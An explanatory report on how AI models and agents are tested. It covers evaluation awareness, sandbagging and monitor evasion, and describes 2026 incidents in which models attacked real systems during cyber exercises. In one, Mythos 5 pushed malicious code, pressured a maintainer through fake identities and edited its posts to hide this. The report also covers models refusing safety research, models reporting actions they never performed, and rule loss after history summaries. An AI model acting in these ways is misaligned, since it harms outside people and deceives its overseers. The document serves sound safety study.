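Agents often work through much longer histories than a chatbot does, and a user may give them a safety rule only once, at the start. Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents*, tested what happens when the user later returns to the task. In their example, someone tells an agent to ask before deleting any email, talks to it about other things, then asks it to continue cleaning the inbox. They ran 103 scenarios five times in each of four versions. GPT-5.5 completed the task but broke the rule in these percentages of runs:

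| | User repeats the rule | User stated the rule only earlier |
|---|---|---|
| Short history | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Long history | 1.0 | 12.4 |

Neither a long history nor leaving the rule unrepeated did measurable harm alone. The violations came from combining them, so a developer who varies only one of the two would not test the interaction. Testing every pair of settings, as NIST recommends, would expose it with four versions of each task.

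Agents can lose rules when their history becomes too long and the software around the model replaces the older parts with a summary. Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, gave seven models rules such as never emailing anyone outside the company. No model broke a rule while it was in view. After the software summarized the history, the models broke rules in 30 percent of runs. Chen examined 81 runs more closely and found that the agents never broke a rule that the summary had kept, but broke 40 percent of those it had left out.

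This failure can appear only after the first summary, so it resembles the Patriot failure more closely than a fading safeguard does. A test that ends before then can't reveal it, however often it is repeated. Chen made the summaries very short, which makes losing the rule more likely, and two of the seven models almost never broke the rule. The fix is easy, since violations stopped when the software put the rule back after each summary.

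*The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long-running agents, points out that long tasks also give rare mistakes more chances to happen. If an agent has a one in 1,000 chance of breaking a rule at each step, independent of the other steps, it has about a 5 percent chance of breaking a rule at least once in a 50-step test and about a 63 percent chance in a 1,000-step job.

### Undoing a release

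OpenAI and Anthropic could withdraw their faulty changes, unlike the builders of Ariane 5. Late on Sunday, April 27, OpenAI changed ChatGPT's system prompt to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of GPT-4o, which took about 24 hours. Engineers can also send new software to some spacecraft, but the corrections for Lunar Trailblazer came too late.

The faults lasted for very different lengths of time:

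| Fault | Reached users | Reversed or fixed | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o's sycophancy | April 24, 2025 | April 29 | 5 |
| Claude's routing error | August 5, 2025 | September 4 to 16 | 30 to 42 |
| Claude's stray characters | August 25, 2025 | September 2 | 8 |
| Claude Code's deleted reasoning | March 26, 2026 | April 10 | 15 |
| Claude Code's short answers | April 16, 2026 | April 20 | 4 |

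A company can restore an old version quickly once it knows what to restore. ChatGPT's flattery was easy to notice, but the routing error at first affected fewer than one request in 100, and Anthropic had trouble distinguishing the complaints from ordinary grumbling. In both of its accounts of the faults, Anthropic credits users' reports with helping to find them. OpenAI had no earlier version whose safeguards didn't weaken in long conversations, so it had to train better models.

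A company that can reverse a release can also learn from limited use. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model that was built to work alone for long periods and behaved in unwanted ways its evaluations had missed. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests and trained the model to remember instructions better during long tasks. It then restored limited access with closer monitoring. OpenAI concludes that "no fixed evaluation suite can anticipate every behavior", so developers need to be able to pause or reverse a release.

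This is a good argument for staged release when a fault does little harm before somebody notices it, but a weaker one when the harm is immediate. Restoring the old GPT-4o did not take back the advice people had already received, and withdrawing an agent does not recover the data it has destroyed. The more freedom companies give agents to act without approval, the less they can rely on a rollback to make up for a missing test.

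## 2025 to 2026: AI models that recognise tests, and tests that reached real systems

The tests that missed ChatGPT's flattery and Claude's server faults lacked the conditions in which those faults appeared. Adding those conditions won't help if a model recognises the test and changes its behaviour, and by 2026 there was good evidence that some models could do both. In summer 2026, developers and the UK government also disclosed that models in cybersecurity exercises had acted against real companies and people, sometimes while writing that everything around them was simulated.

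### Measuring evaluation awareness

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell that it is in a test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) traces the term to Needham and colleagues, who showed in 2025 that leading models could distinguish records of tests from records of ordinary use. Researchers mostly measure it in three ways:

- They ask the model. When it has finished a task, they add a question to the same conversation about whether the task was an evaluation or real use.
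- They read what the model wrote while it worked, including its reasoning, and count the runs in which it mentions that this might be a test.
- They show the model two transcripts, one from a test and one from real use, and ask which is the test. A model that guesses will be right half the time.

Asking a model whether it is being tested can suggest the idea, so a model that answers "yes" may not have considered it while working. Reading the model's reasoning can miss cases where it recognises a test without writing that down. The paired comparison measures recognition in unusually easy conditions, since a model at work sees only one situation and has nothing to compare it with.

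Some researchers also look for signs in a model's internal activity that it recognises a test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* cites a warning that these signs may reflect the prompt's format instead, and recommends using several measures together.

### The UK institute's case study

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the British government's body for testing advanced models, used all three methods in one project. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested whether Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 would sabotage safety research when working as research assistants inside an AI company.

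The scenarios took place in a fictional deployment inside Anthropic. A second AI model wrote the users' messages and made up the result of every command, using an open-source tool called Petri. The standard version of Petri often produced suspiciously convenient tools and obviously fake results, so the team built a version that closely imitated Claude Code by studying the real product's requests.

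To check how realistic this was, they needed examples of real use, and took them from AISI's own work with Claude Code. They then compared three sets of transcripts:

1. real tasks in the real Claude Code
2. the same tasks, run again in the simulation
3. the sabotage scenarios, run in the simulation.

The first two sets differ only in their surroundings, so a model that can tell them apart must have detected something artificial about the simulation. The third set also has different tasks.

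The Claude models could barely distinguish the first set from the second. The best of them, Opus 4.5, picked out the simulation 62 percent of the time, and most did worse than guessing. But they all recognised that the sabotage scenarios looked more like tests than real use did. They often explained that the situations were unusually sensitive and high-stakes. The improved simulation had removed most of the artificial clues, but the models could still recognise the test from the tasks themselves.

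Without any prompting, the models mentioned the possibility of a test in these percentages of cases:

| Model | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.5 | 36.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (pre-release) | 12.7 | 17.1 |

GPT-5 never mentioned it, but AISI could not read GPT-5's reasoning, so the zero count is weak evidence. The figures also depend on which attempts researchers count, because the simulator could rewind the conversation and try something else when a model became suspicious or refused to help. Counting only the last attempt would miss earlier suspicion, so Souly and colleagues also measured how often it arose across all attempts.

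They found no sabotage. An automated grader flagged a few runs, but people reviewed a sample of these and judged every run in the sample to be a false alarm. But Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 often refused the work openly, especially research meant to change a model's values or make it less inclined to preserve itself. Sonnet 4.5 also refused a request in real use, when an AISI researcher asked it to help format the scenario descriptions for the case study.

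Souly and colleagues treat the result as initial evidence that these models don't sabotage safety research. They acknowledge that their tests could have missed a model that sabotaged research only when it was very confident it wouldn't be caught.

### Recognising, saying and acting

Three claims about evaluation awareness are easily confused: that a model can recognise a test, that it says so, and that it behaves differently as a result. Each needs its own evidence, because measuring one does not settle the others.

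In a later AISI study, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) put eight recent models through 100 simulated cybersecurity exercises that were really tests of alignment. Claude Mythos 5 mentioned in its reasoning that the exercise might be an alignment test in only 2 percent of runs. When the researchers asked it afterwards what the exercise was for, it identified an alignment test 45 percent of the time. The question may have prompted some of those answers, but someone who read only the reasoning would probably have underestimated how often the model could recognise the test.

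In some tests, models now very often voice suspicion that they are being tested. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reported that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 percent of cases. This figure isn't directly comparable with the 17 percent for Opus 4.5, because the tests were different. It also includes runs in which the model merely considered the idea, and Souly and colleagues found that models often mention a possible test and later reason confidently as if the situation were real.

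A low figure may become less reassuring, because models need to write down less of their reasoning. The Chinese news site 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) summarises AISI's measurements. Without writing out any working, GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The previous best was problems that would take such a student about six minutes. Recent models are also better at leaving a topic out of their reasoning when told to, though they struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. AISI had no data on how often they do this in ordinary use.

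The best evidence for the third claim, that recognition changes behaviour, comes from experiments that change only a model's suspicion that it is being tested. In 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, a company that tests AI models for deception, edited models' written reasoning and counted covert actions, such as breaking a rule and hiding it. Removing remarks about being in a test raised the rate of covert actions from 13.2 to 24.2 percent. In a separate comparison, adding such remarks lowered it from 24.5 to 18.6 percent. Suspicion therefore affected behaviour, but these models still took covert actions fairly often just after writing that they might be in a test.

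Outsiders have less evidence about newer models. The system card for Mythos 5.2 reports an audit in which an investigator examined the model's internal activity for signs that it was treating the situation as a test. A judge model then scored each transcript from 1 to 10, and a score of at least 6 meant that this recognition was connected to a definite choice. Mythos 5.2 reached that score in 43 percent of transcripts, compared with 32 to 36 percent for three other recent Claude models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) objects that the card doesn't report how the choices changed or by how much. The objection is fair, because a model might become more careful if it thinks someone is watching, or less careful if it thinks nobody can get hurt, and the 43 percent could include both.

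### Sandbagging

A model that recognises a test may behave better than usual in an alignment evaluation, or do badly on purpose in a dangerous-capability evaluation, which is called sandbagging. For example, a model that could break into 30 percent of a set of practice servers might stop at 12 percent to stay under a 20 percent threshold. Testers couldn't tell from the score whether the model had sandbagged, done its best, or been held back by a poor scaffold. Repeating the test would only make them more confident in the score.

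A model may be underperforming on purpose if it fails easy tasks while solving harder ones, or if it scores far below what its results on related tests would predict. But a model that can choose which tasks to fail may also be able to avoid an obvious pattern.

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6 Astra, when prompted to underperform, can do so "in ways that evade even sandbagging-specific monitors". This doesn't show that the model sandbags unprompted, but it does make a clean report from such a monitor weaker evidence that a model is not sandbagging. Suppose a monitor never raises a false alarm but catches only one sandbagged test in ten. An evaluator who thought sandbagging was 50 percent likely before the test should still think it about 47 percent likely after the monitor finds nothing.

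### Whether suspicion spoils a test

Souly and colleagues argue that some suspicion is harmless. They distinguish suspicion caused by the environment, such as a fake-looking error message that appears only in tests, from suspicion caused by the task. A model asked to help retrain its own replacement might be just as suspicious of a real request from a company as of a simulated one. If the same tasks occur equally often in tests and in real use, the test can still represent real use.

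Suppose a model misbehaves in 1 percent of runs when it suspects a test and in 20 percent when it does not. If it suspects a test in 90 percent of runs, both during testing and after release, it will misbehave 2.9 percent of the time in both settings, and the test result will be accurate. If it suspects a test in only 10 percent of runs with real users, its rate of misbehaviour after release will be 18.1 percent, about six times the rate measured in testing.

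The argument therefore depends on how often real work looks like a test. Souly and colleagues acknowledge that companies probably don't yet use models for many of the high-stakes tasks in question. A task that seems strange now may become routine, and the model could then become less likely to take it for a test while its other behaviour stayed the same.

Apollo Research (2026) raises a more serious problem, which is that a system capable of deception and able to recognise tests might behave well during them and differently once released. Such a system would have a reason to look for any difference between testing and deployment, so making the test tasks match real ones would not be enough. AISI's argument works for a model that only becomes cautious when a request looks odd, but much less well for one that is trying to pass. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*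 (2026) reports that Claude 4.6 voiced awareness of being tested so often that Apollo Research concluded its tests could not provide reliable evidence of the model's alignment.

Volkswagen's engineers wrote code that recognised tests into their cars, so investigators could find it and the company could remove it. A language model can learn from its training what tests look like, and there is no such code to delete.

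Bad behaviour during a suspected test is easier to interpret. Järviniemi and colleagues advise developers not to dismiss it on the grounds that the model had recognised that the situation was not real, because models sometimes also write that they are in a simulation when they are not. The researchers had a recent example from AISI's own work.

### AISI's test in July 2026

In late July 2026, AISI was comparing two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where a model practises hacking. According to its *Incident Report*, AISI ran seven models on a challenge a total of 122 times. In ten of those runs, an agent acted against people or organisations outside the exercise. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 of them by Mythos 5.

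In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project unrelated to the test. It then used invented identities to pressure the project's maintainer, the person who decides which changes to accept. When someone challenged the code in public, the model edited its earlier posts to look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code. AISI's security team noticed unusual traffic on July 28 and stopped every run within an hour of the alert. It has found no evidence of real-world harm, but says that in several cases only human vigilance prevented it.

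AISI had deliberately given the model internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks, both normal in its tests, so the model had not escaped from anything. Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, therefore found the attacks "entirely unsurprising". Those settings made the attacks possible, but they don't explain why one model was responsible for most of them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 went out of bounds in nine of its 43 runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in one of 35, and the other five models in none of their 44.

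In some runs, a mistake in the prompt ruled out the intended solution, which made the task close to impossible within the rules. AISI thinks this encouraged the model to look elsewhere, but the model also went out of bounds in some runs where it had everything it needed.

### Telling the model that its target was real

During the attack, Mythos 5 referred to the people it was targeting as "personas". If it really believed they were characters in the exercise, the main fault lay with the test. Järviniemi and colleagues investigated whether it believed this by replaying the incident in a simulation with no internet connection.

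The researchers stopped the run just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code, added statements to the software's summary of the model's earlier work, and let it continue. The statements indicated in various ways that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the test and that the internet was real. With 16 of these statements added, Mythos 5 still attacked in every run. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in three of 25 runs.

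They also stopped at the same point and asked the model about its target. After about four added statements on average, it answered more often than not that the attack would harm a real person and was outside the exercise, yet the added evidence did not change its actions. Shevlane and colleagues had warned in 2023 that what an agent says about shutdown is weak evidence of what it would do, and this experiment measured the same gap between statements and actions. Five of the six other models in the replay also often attacked in situations where, if asked, they said attacking would do harm. The sixth, Claude Opus 5.5, never attacked.

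Mythos 5 often gave bad reasons for believing that its target was simulated. For example, it inferred that the project's maintainer must be an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, though many human programmers keep such a file. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of invalid argument, and every one they observed supported the conclusion that let the model carry on. They call this motivated reasoning and suspect that training had favoured finishing the task, but they had no access to training details that could confirm this.

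Anthropic reached a similar verdict, calling the episode "a serious failure of alignment" (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers*). It also reported that its newer models began the same attack far less often in replays.

### Better behaviour or better recognition

That improvement is hard to interpret. In AISI's 100 simulated exercises, the models tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in these percentages of runs:

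| Model | Attempted delivery |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1 |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0 |

The Claude models released after Mythos 5 did much better, but they were also much more likely to suspect they were in an alignment evaluation. Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell how much of the improvement came from better alignment and how much from recognising evaluations more often.

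GPT-6 Astra's 32 percent result may overstate what it would do on a real network. In 89 percent of its runs it correctly wrote that the results of its commands were fabricated, so it may have attacked because no real people seemed to be involved. Recognising a simulation can therefore make a model look more dangerous than it is, even though recognising an alignment test can make it look safer.

A low score in the table isn't a general rate either. GPT-5.5 never attempted delivery, but when it held back it mostly cited practical obstacles, so it might act differently if the attack were easier. When Anthropic built its own exercise with no permitted solution, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took seriously harmful actions about 30 percent of the time, against roughly 80 percent for Mythos 5. The two simulations differed in many ways, so these results don't contradict AISI's figures of 1 and 0.3 percent,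 but they show how much such rates depend on the scenario.

### Incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic

AISI's case was one of several that summer. OpenAI disclosed that, during testing, some of its models had reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that this disclosure led Anthropic to search about 141,000 records of its own cybersecurity tests. On July 30, Anthropic announced three incidents.

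Anthropic later discovered that the search had missed some records, and those contained a fourth. It then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. In the four incidents:

- Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public software library. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model went on to enter a real security company's database.
- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.
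- An internal research model broke into other organisations' accounts, but stopped when it realised that they were real.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it had been unable to abandon its task.

The third case looks like good judgement, but when Anthropic replayed it from earlier points, the model usually carried on with the attack.

The same outside partner had built all four exercises. According to the prompts, Claude had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because Claude had repeatedly written that its surroundings were simulated. In September, Anthropic withdrew that explanation and said it should not have made strong claims about Claude's beliefs "based solely on what Claude said it believed".

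One reason for the change was an experiment in which Anthropic showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 individual results that the model had seen during the incident, without the history that led up to them. The copies were much more likely to conclude that the system was real. This is a problem for measuring awareness by reading a model's reasoning, because a statement such as "this is a simulation" may be a justification for continuing instead of a report of what the model has recognised. Anthropic also found that one of its newer monitors, which reads the reasoning after a run, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the model's argument.

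Anthropic's pre-release tests had given no warning of misconduct this severe. None of them had included a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and could not be solved within the rules. But milder forms had appeared in earlier system cards, such as Claude Mythos Preview searching for users' credentials during a task. As with the power resets on Lunar Trailblazer, people had seen the symptom beforehand but had not expected it to become so serious.

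### What the evaluators had assumed

Both organisations had relied on beliefs about their tests that turned out to be false:

| Who | Assumption | What was true |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and its partner | The exercises had no internet access | An error had left them connected |
| AISI | Agents would use the internet to download tools for the task | Some used it to act against real people |
| AISI | The task had a solution within the rules | In some runs the prompt ruled it out |
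| AISI | A model with alignment training needed no explicit ban on deceiving outsiders | Mythos 5 deceived them without being asked to |

Anthropic was wrong about whether the exercise had internet access, which someone could have checked by trying to open a web page from inside it. AISI knew the connection was open but misjudged what a model would do with it. It had accepted the risk with earlier, weaker models and, by its own account, did not revisit that decision quickly enough. Similarly, the Patriot's designers had made a reasonable assumption about running time that stopped being true when the Army began using the system differently.

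A source told Axios that AISI and the companies had not fully agreed on procedures and safeguards, so each side had its own idea of how a test with internet access would run (*Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing*, 2026). This was an interface mismatch between teams, much like the one between Mars Climate Orbiter's engineers and navigators.

After the alert, AISI stopped all related evaluations and cut off its staff's access to the most capable models. It now requires a specific reason for giving a model internet access. It is also adding monitors that can block an action during a test, and checks that the intended solution works. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes better containment and monitoring, and new practices for outside evaluators.

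OpenAI halted some of its work twice. In August, Axios reported that OpenAI was pausing part of its reinforcement learning (training by reward) for two weeks. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, after a research model gained limited internet access. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), its frontier training now runs without live internet access.

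These precautions make tests less realistic. AISI had opened the connection because a real attacker would have one, the same reasoning as "test like you fly". A sealed exercise is safer, but it may understate what a model can do and give the model more reason to suspect a test. Spacecraft engineers make the same trade when they replace explosives with a simulator, and the loss of WIRE shows that the substitute can hide a fault. However, a spacecraft can't notice the substitute and change its behaviour, as a model might.

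## 2026: testing on real usage data, outside review and staged release

Models can easily recognise a test that is isolated from the real world, but testing them in the real world can hurt people. In 2026 AI companies and outside researchers tried to get around this problem by testing unreleased models on past conversations with real users, making invented tests more realistic, bringing outside evaluators into the companies and releasing models in stages.

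Each remedy helps meet only some of the six conditions that make a passed test good evidence: the right product, realistic conditions, a correct measurement, enough trials, a model that behaves the same when nobody is testing it, and somebody who acts on a bad result.

### Replaying real conversations

In deployment simulation, a developer gives an unreleased model the beginnings of real conversations and examines what it writes next. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, explain how OpenAI does this for ChatGPT:

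1. The team takes a random sample of recent conversations with an earlier model, after software has removed names and other identifying details. It cuts each conversation off just after one of the user's messages.
2. The new model writes the next reply.
3. An automated audit searches the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking.
4. Another AI model, working from fixed instructions, grades the replies for each known kind of misbehaviour. The share of bad replies is the forecast.
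5. After the release, the team runs the same graders on real conversations with the new model and compares the result with the forecast.

For example, if 30 of 100,000 replayed replies contain harassment, OpenAI expects about the same rate after release. Most older tests can't predict that rate because they use prompts written or chosen to be difficult. OpenAI's Challenging Prompts, for instance, are real messages that made earlier models misbehave.

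Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026 with four GPT-5-series models. They made their forecasts for GPT-5.4 without looking at its results, though they improved the method after its release. They reconstructed the forecasts for earlier models afterwards.

When a kind of misbehaviour became at least 1.5 times more or less common, the simulation predicted the direction correctly 84 percent of the time. Challenging Prompts covered 13 of these changes, and got 7 right where the simulation got 12. The forecast rates were generally within a factor of two to five of the real ones. Here are some of the results for GPT-5.4, per 100,000 replies:

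| Misbehaviour | Real rate for GPT-5.2 | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Real rate for GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 24.9 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.8 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Self-harm | 5.0 | 5.5 | 3.7 |

For harassment and self-harm, assuming no change would have been more accurate than the simulation. The simulation was more accurate than that assumption for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, but its average score was no better. Developers most need a warning when rates really change, and in those cases the simulation did better, with more accurate predictions for 8 of 11.

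#### Calculator hacking

The audit's one discovery was "calculator hacking", in which GPT-5.1 sometimes used its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. Williams and colleagues know of no other significant new misbehaviour in ChatGPT during the period, and they found that their audit would have caught this one before release. They already knew about the behaviour when they ran this check, so the result is only modest evidence that the audit would find an unknown problem.

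Calculator hacking also produced the worst forecast for GPT-5.4. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues mainly blame a mismatch between the software they used for the replay and the software that runs ChatGPT. They say they have since addressed it. A replay that bypasses the live servers also can't reveal faults in those servers, such as the ones Anthropic had in 2025.

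#### Suspicion and grading

Replayed conversations looked much less like tests to GPT-5.2 than traditional tests did. When Williams and colleagues asked the model to classify records of its own work, it labelled at least 98.9 percent of those from traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.4 percent of those from real conversations. It often recognised tests by their format, such as exam-style questions. On this and two other measures of evaluation awareness, the replays were within a factor of 2.6 of real use. But GPT-5.2 was continuing its own earlier conversations, whereas a new model has to continue an older model's and might notice that the previous replies don't sound like its own.

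Deployment simulation therefore best supports two of the six conditions: that the test resembles ordinary use, and that the model behaves as it would outside a test. It does little to show that the measurements are correct. The same graders produce both the forecast and the result after release, so if they miss half of all harassment, both figures will be half the true rate and can still match. OpenAI had validated its graders separately, but an accurate forecast is not further evidence that they work. Someone still has to decide what forecast rate is too high to release the model.

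### Rare failures, agents and new products

If 10,000 replayed conversations produce no failures, the 3/n rule for clean test records rules out only failure rates above about 3 in 10,000. A service that handles a billion conversations could still have 300,000 failures.

OpenAI's larger samples give tighter limits. The company examined about 700,000 real replies from GPT-5.4 after release. If a known kind of failure had never appeared among them, the rule would have put its rate at no more than about 4,300 in a billion. For unknown kinds, Williams and colleagues assumed that their audit would notice a pattern only after ten examples, which raised the limit to about 29,000 in a billion. A catastrophe that happens once in 10 million conversations would have only about a 10 percent chance of appearing in a sample of one million. Testers can sample more of the risky conversations and correct for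 this in the calculation, but only if they can guess which ones are risky.

Agents are harder to replay than chatbots. The old record contains the results of the old model's commands, but the new model may issue different commands. Developers can't let it act on live systems, because it might do the damage they are trying to predict. OpenAI's researchers instead had another model simulate the results, and tried this on about 120,000 records of staff using Codex, the company's programming agent. They gave the simulator the original record, a copy of the code as it was at the time, a database of earlier results and read-only access to online services.

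A judge model then compared real and simulated work and tried to pick the real one. It wrongly picked the simulation 11.6 percent of the time with none of these aids and 49.5 percent of the time with all of them, about what guessing would produce. This is a strong result for programming, where a company can save the exact state of the code. It may not carry over to an agent that emails strangers, because nobody has a record of how a stranger would have replied to a different email.

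A new product has no past conversations to replay. Before OpenAI launched its always-on Dots agents, for example, records of ordinary chats could have shown how the underlying model answers questions, but not what it does when left running with access to someone's accounts.

#### Privacy

OpenAI used only conversations from people who let it use their data to improve its models. It left out temporary chats, business accounts and conversations with attached files, and it published only overall rates. Even so, removing names may not make a conversation anonymous if the user describes a rare illness and a small town. The exclusions protect people but make the sample less representative, especially if users save their most sensitive questions for temporary chats.

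Public data avoid some of this conflict. WildChat is a collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024 with users who agreed to publication in return for free access to ChatGPT. Forecasts based on it were wrong by an average factor of 2.4, compared with 1.75 for OpenAI's recent data, and correctly predicted which of two models would do better 64 percent of the time. The WildChat forecasts are much less accurate, but outsiders can use the data to test a company's models without seeing anybody's private messages.

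### More realistic invented tests

Few ordinary users give a model the chance to sabotage safety research, so testers still have to invent such situations. In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026) tried two ways to make these situations more convincing. Both build on Petri, the simulation tool that AISI used in its sabotage tests.

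The first, critique refinement, uses extra computing on each input the tested model will see. The simulator drafts four versions of its next message. In each of two rounds, a copy of the tested model explains what makes each version look like a test, and the simulator revises it. The copy then picks the most realistic version through a knockout tournament.

The second technique, called DISH, puts the tested model inside a real scaffold, such as Claude Code. The model gets the same system prompt and tool descriptions as in the product, but the simulator still generates the events.

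To measure realism, Ahlqvist and colleagues showed each model pairs of records, one invented and one real, and asked which was more realistic. The table gives the percentage of pairs in which the model chose the invented record. A score of 50 would mean the model couldn't distinguish them.

| Model | General tests, standard Petri | General tests, critique refinement | Coding tests, standard Petri | Coding tests, real scaffold |
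|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 26 | 9 | 21 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2 | 7 | 2 | 3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 1 | 6 | 0.1 | 3 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14 | 23 | 1 | 3 |

Combining the two techniques worked best in the coding tests, but GPT-5.5 still identified the invented record about nine times in ten. The tasks only partly explained how it could tell. Even when the simulator started from the first message of a real programming session, neither technique raised the score of Sonnet 4.6 or Opus 4.8 to 20 percent.

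Stated suspicion fell much further. On a scale from 0 to 1, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.31 for voicing suspicion inside the real scaffold and 0.01 once critique refinement was added. A tester who read only what the model wrote might have thought the problem was nearly solved.

The more realistic tests also revealed different misbehaviour. Sonnet 4.6 became more willing to comply with harmful requests when they were part of routine work. Opus 4.8 more often reported actions it had not performed. GPT-5.5 looked better than before, because much of its bad behaviour in the cruder tests had consisted of drastic steps, such as emailing a regulator, which the realistic scenarios rarely provoked. The older tests had therefore partly measured how models react to dramatic scenarios.

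This work makes the tested product and its surroundings more realistic, and gives a model less reason to behave differently during a test. It doesn't check the graders, and it can reduce coverage because each test takes more resources. With roughly the resources needed for critique refinement, a tester could run an audit of 235 turns instead of 30. Ahlqvist and colleagues also tried this, and found that longer audits revealed more worrying behaviour but were less realistic. They suggest longer audits for models that rarely try to game a test, and realistic ones where gaming is a concern.

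Critique refinement also lets a copy of the tested model help write the test. Ahlqvist and colleagues saw no sign of collusion, but they found that GPT-5.5's suggestions often led the simulator away from the behaviour it was supposed to test.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

A company eventually has to combine its test results into a judgement about risk. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, bases its argument about misalignment on eight claims, including that the company's models probably lack strong covert abilities and that a severe, undiscovered form of misalignment is very unlikely. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), an outside commentary, Anthropic raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low". Anthropic listed as one limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than it believes.

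METR reviewed the argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) said their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low, mainly because the models' abilities were still limited. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples in the confidential version, they also thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

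Their reasoning makes sense, because a model that can't carry out a catastrophic plan is fairly safe even if nobody can determine its goals. But this protection weakens as models improve, and the tests that measure it are becoming too easy. In June, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities. METR still thought Mythos 5 probably couldn't fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, but that judgement depended partly on other evidence, some of it from Anthropic.

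METR had reached a similar verdict before. In May, METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk from models automating research was very low, but found the company's evidence inadequate. For example, Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no". In November, METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but thought that Anthropic's July models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026). Both times, METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion but didn't think Anthropic had shown it. This matters most for the next model, because a method that would produce a "low" rating whatever the actual risk can't warn anyone if the risk is high.

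An outside review like this can check whether the measurements justify the conclusion, but not whether the company tested the right product or described its tests correctly, because Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could also have vetoed their review, although it removed nothing.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Outside testers used to see a model only briefly, just before release. For its September assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) was unpaid and had ten working days of API access, and Anthropic could edit the published summary. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the breach of Hugging Face's systems, which happened much earlier in development.

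In October Anthropic gave six METR researchers access similar to an employee's, including company laptops, office space and internal tools. Anthropic compares them to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some evidence is too sensitive to publish, so outsiders should examine it and report their conclusions. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, but it can remove certain kinds of information, such as customer data and details of a model's architecture. Сизов (2026) reports in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* that METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified.

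OpenAI followed in November with narrower agreements. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as the assessors, each with an agreed scope. The four organizations publish their own findings, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays. Apollo has six people at OpenAI for four months to investigate whether models try to undermine their own or their successors' alignment. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls Apollo's right to explain the limits of its work publicly an essential part of the agreement. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking.

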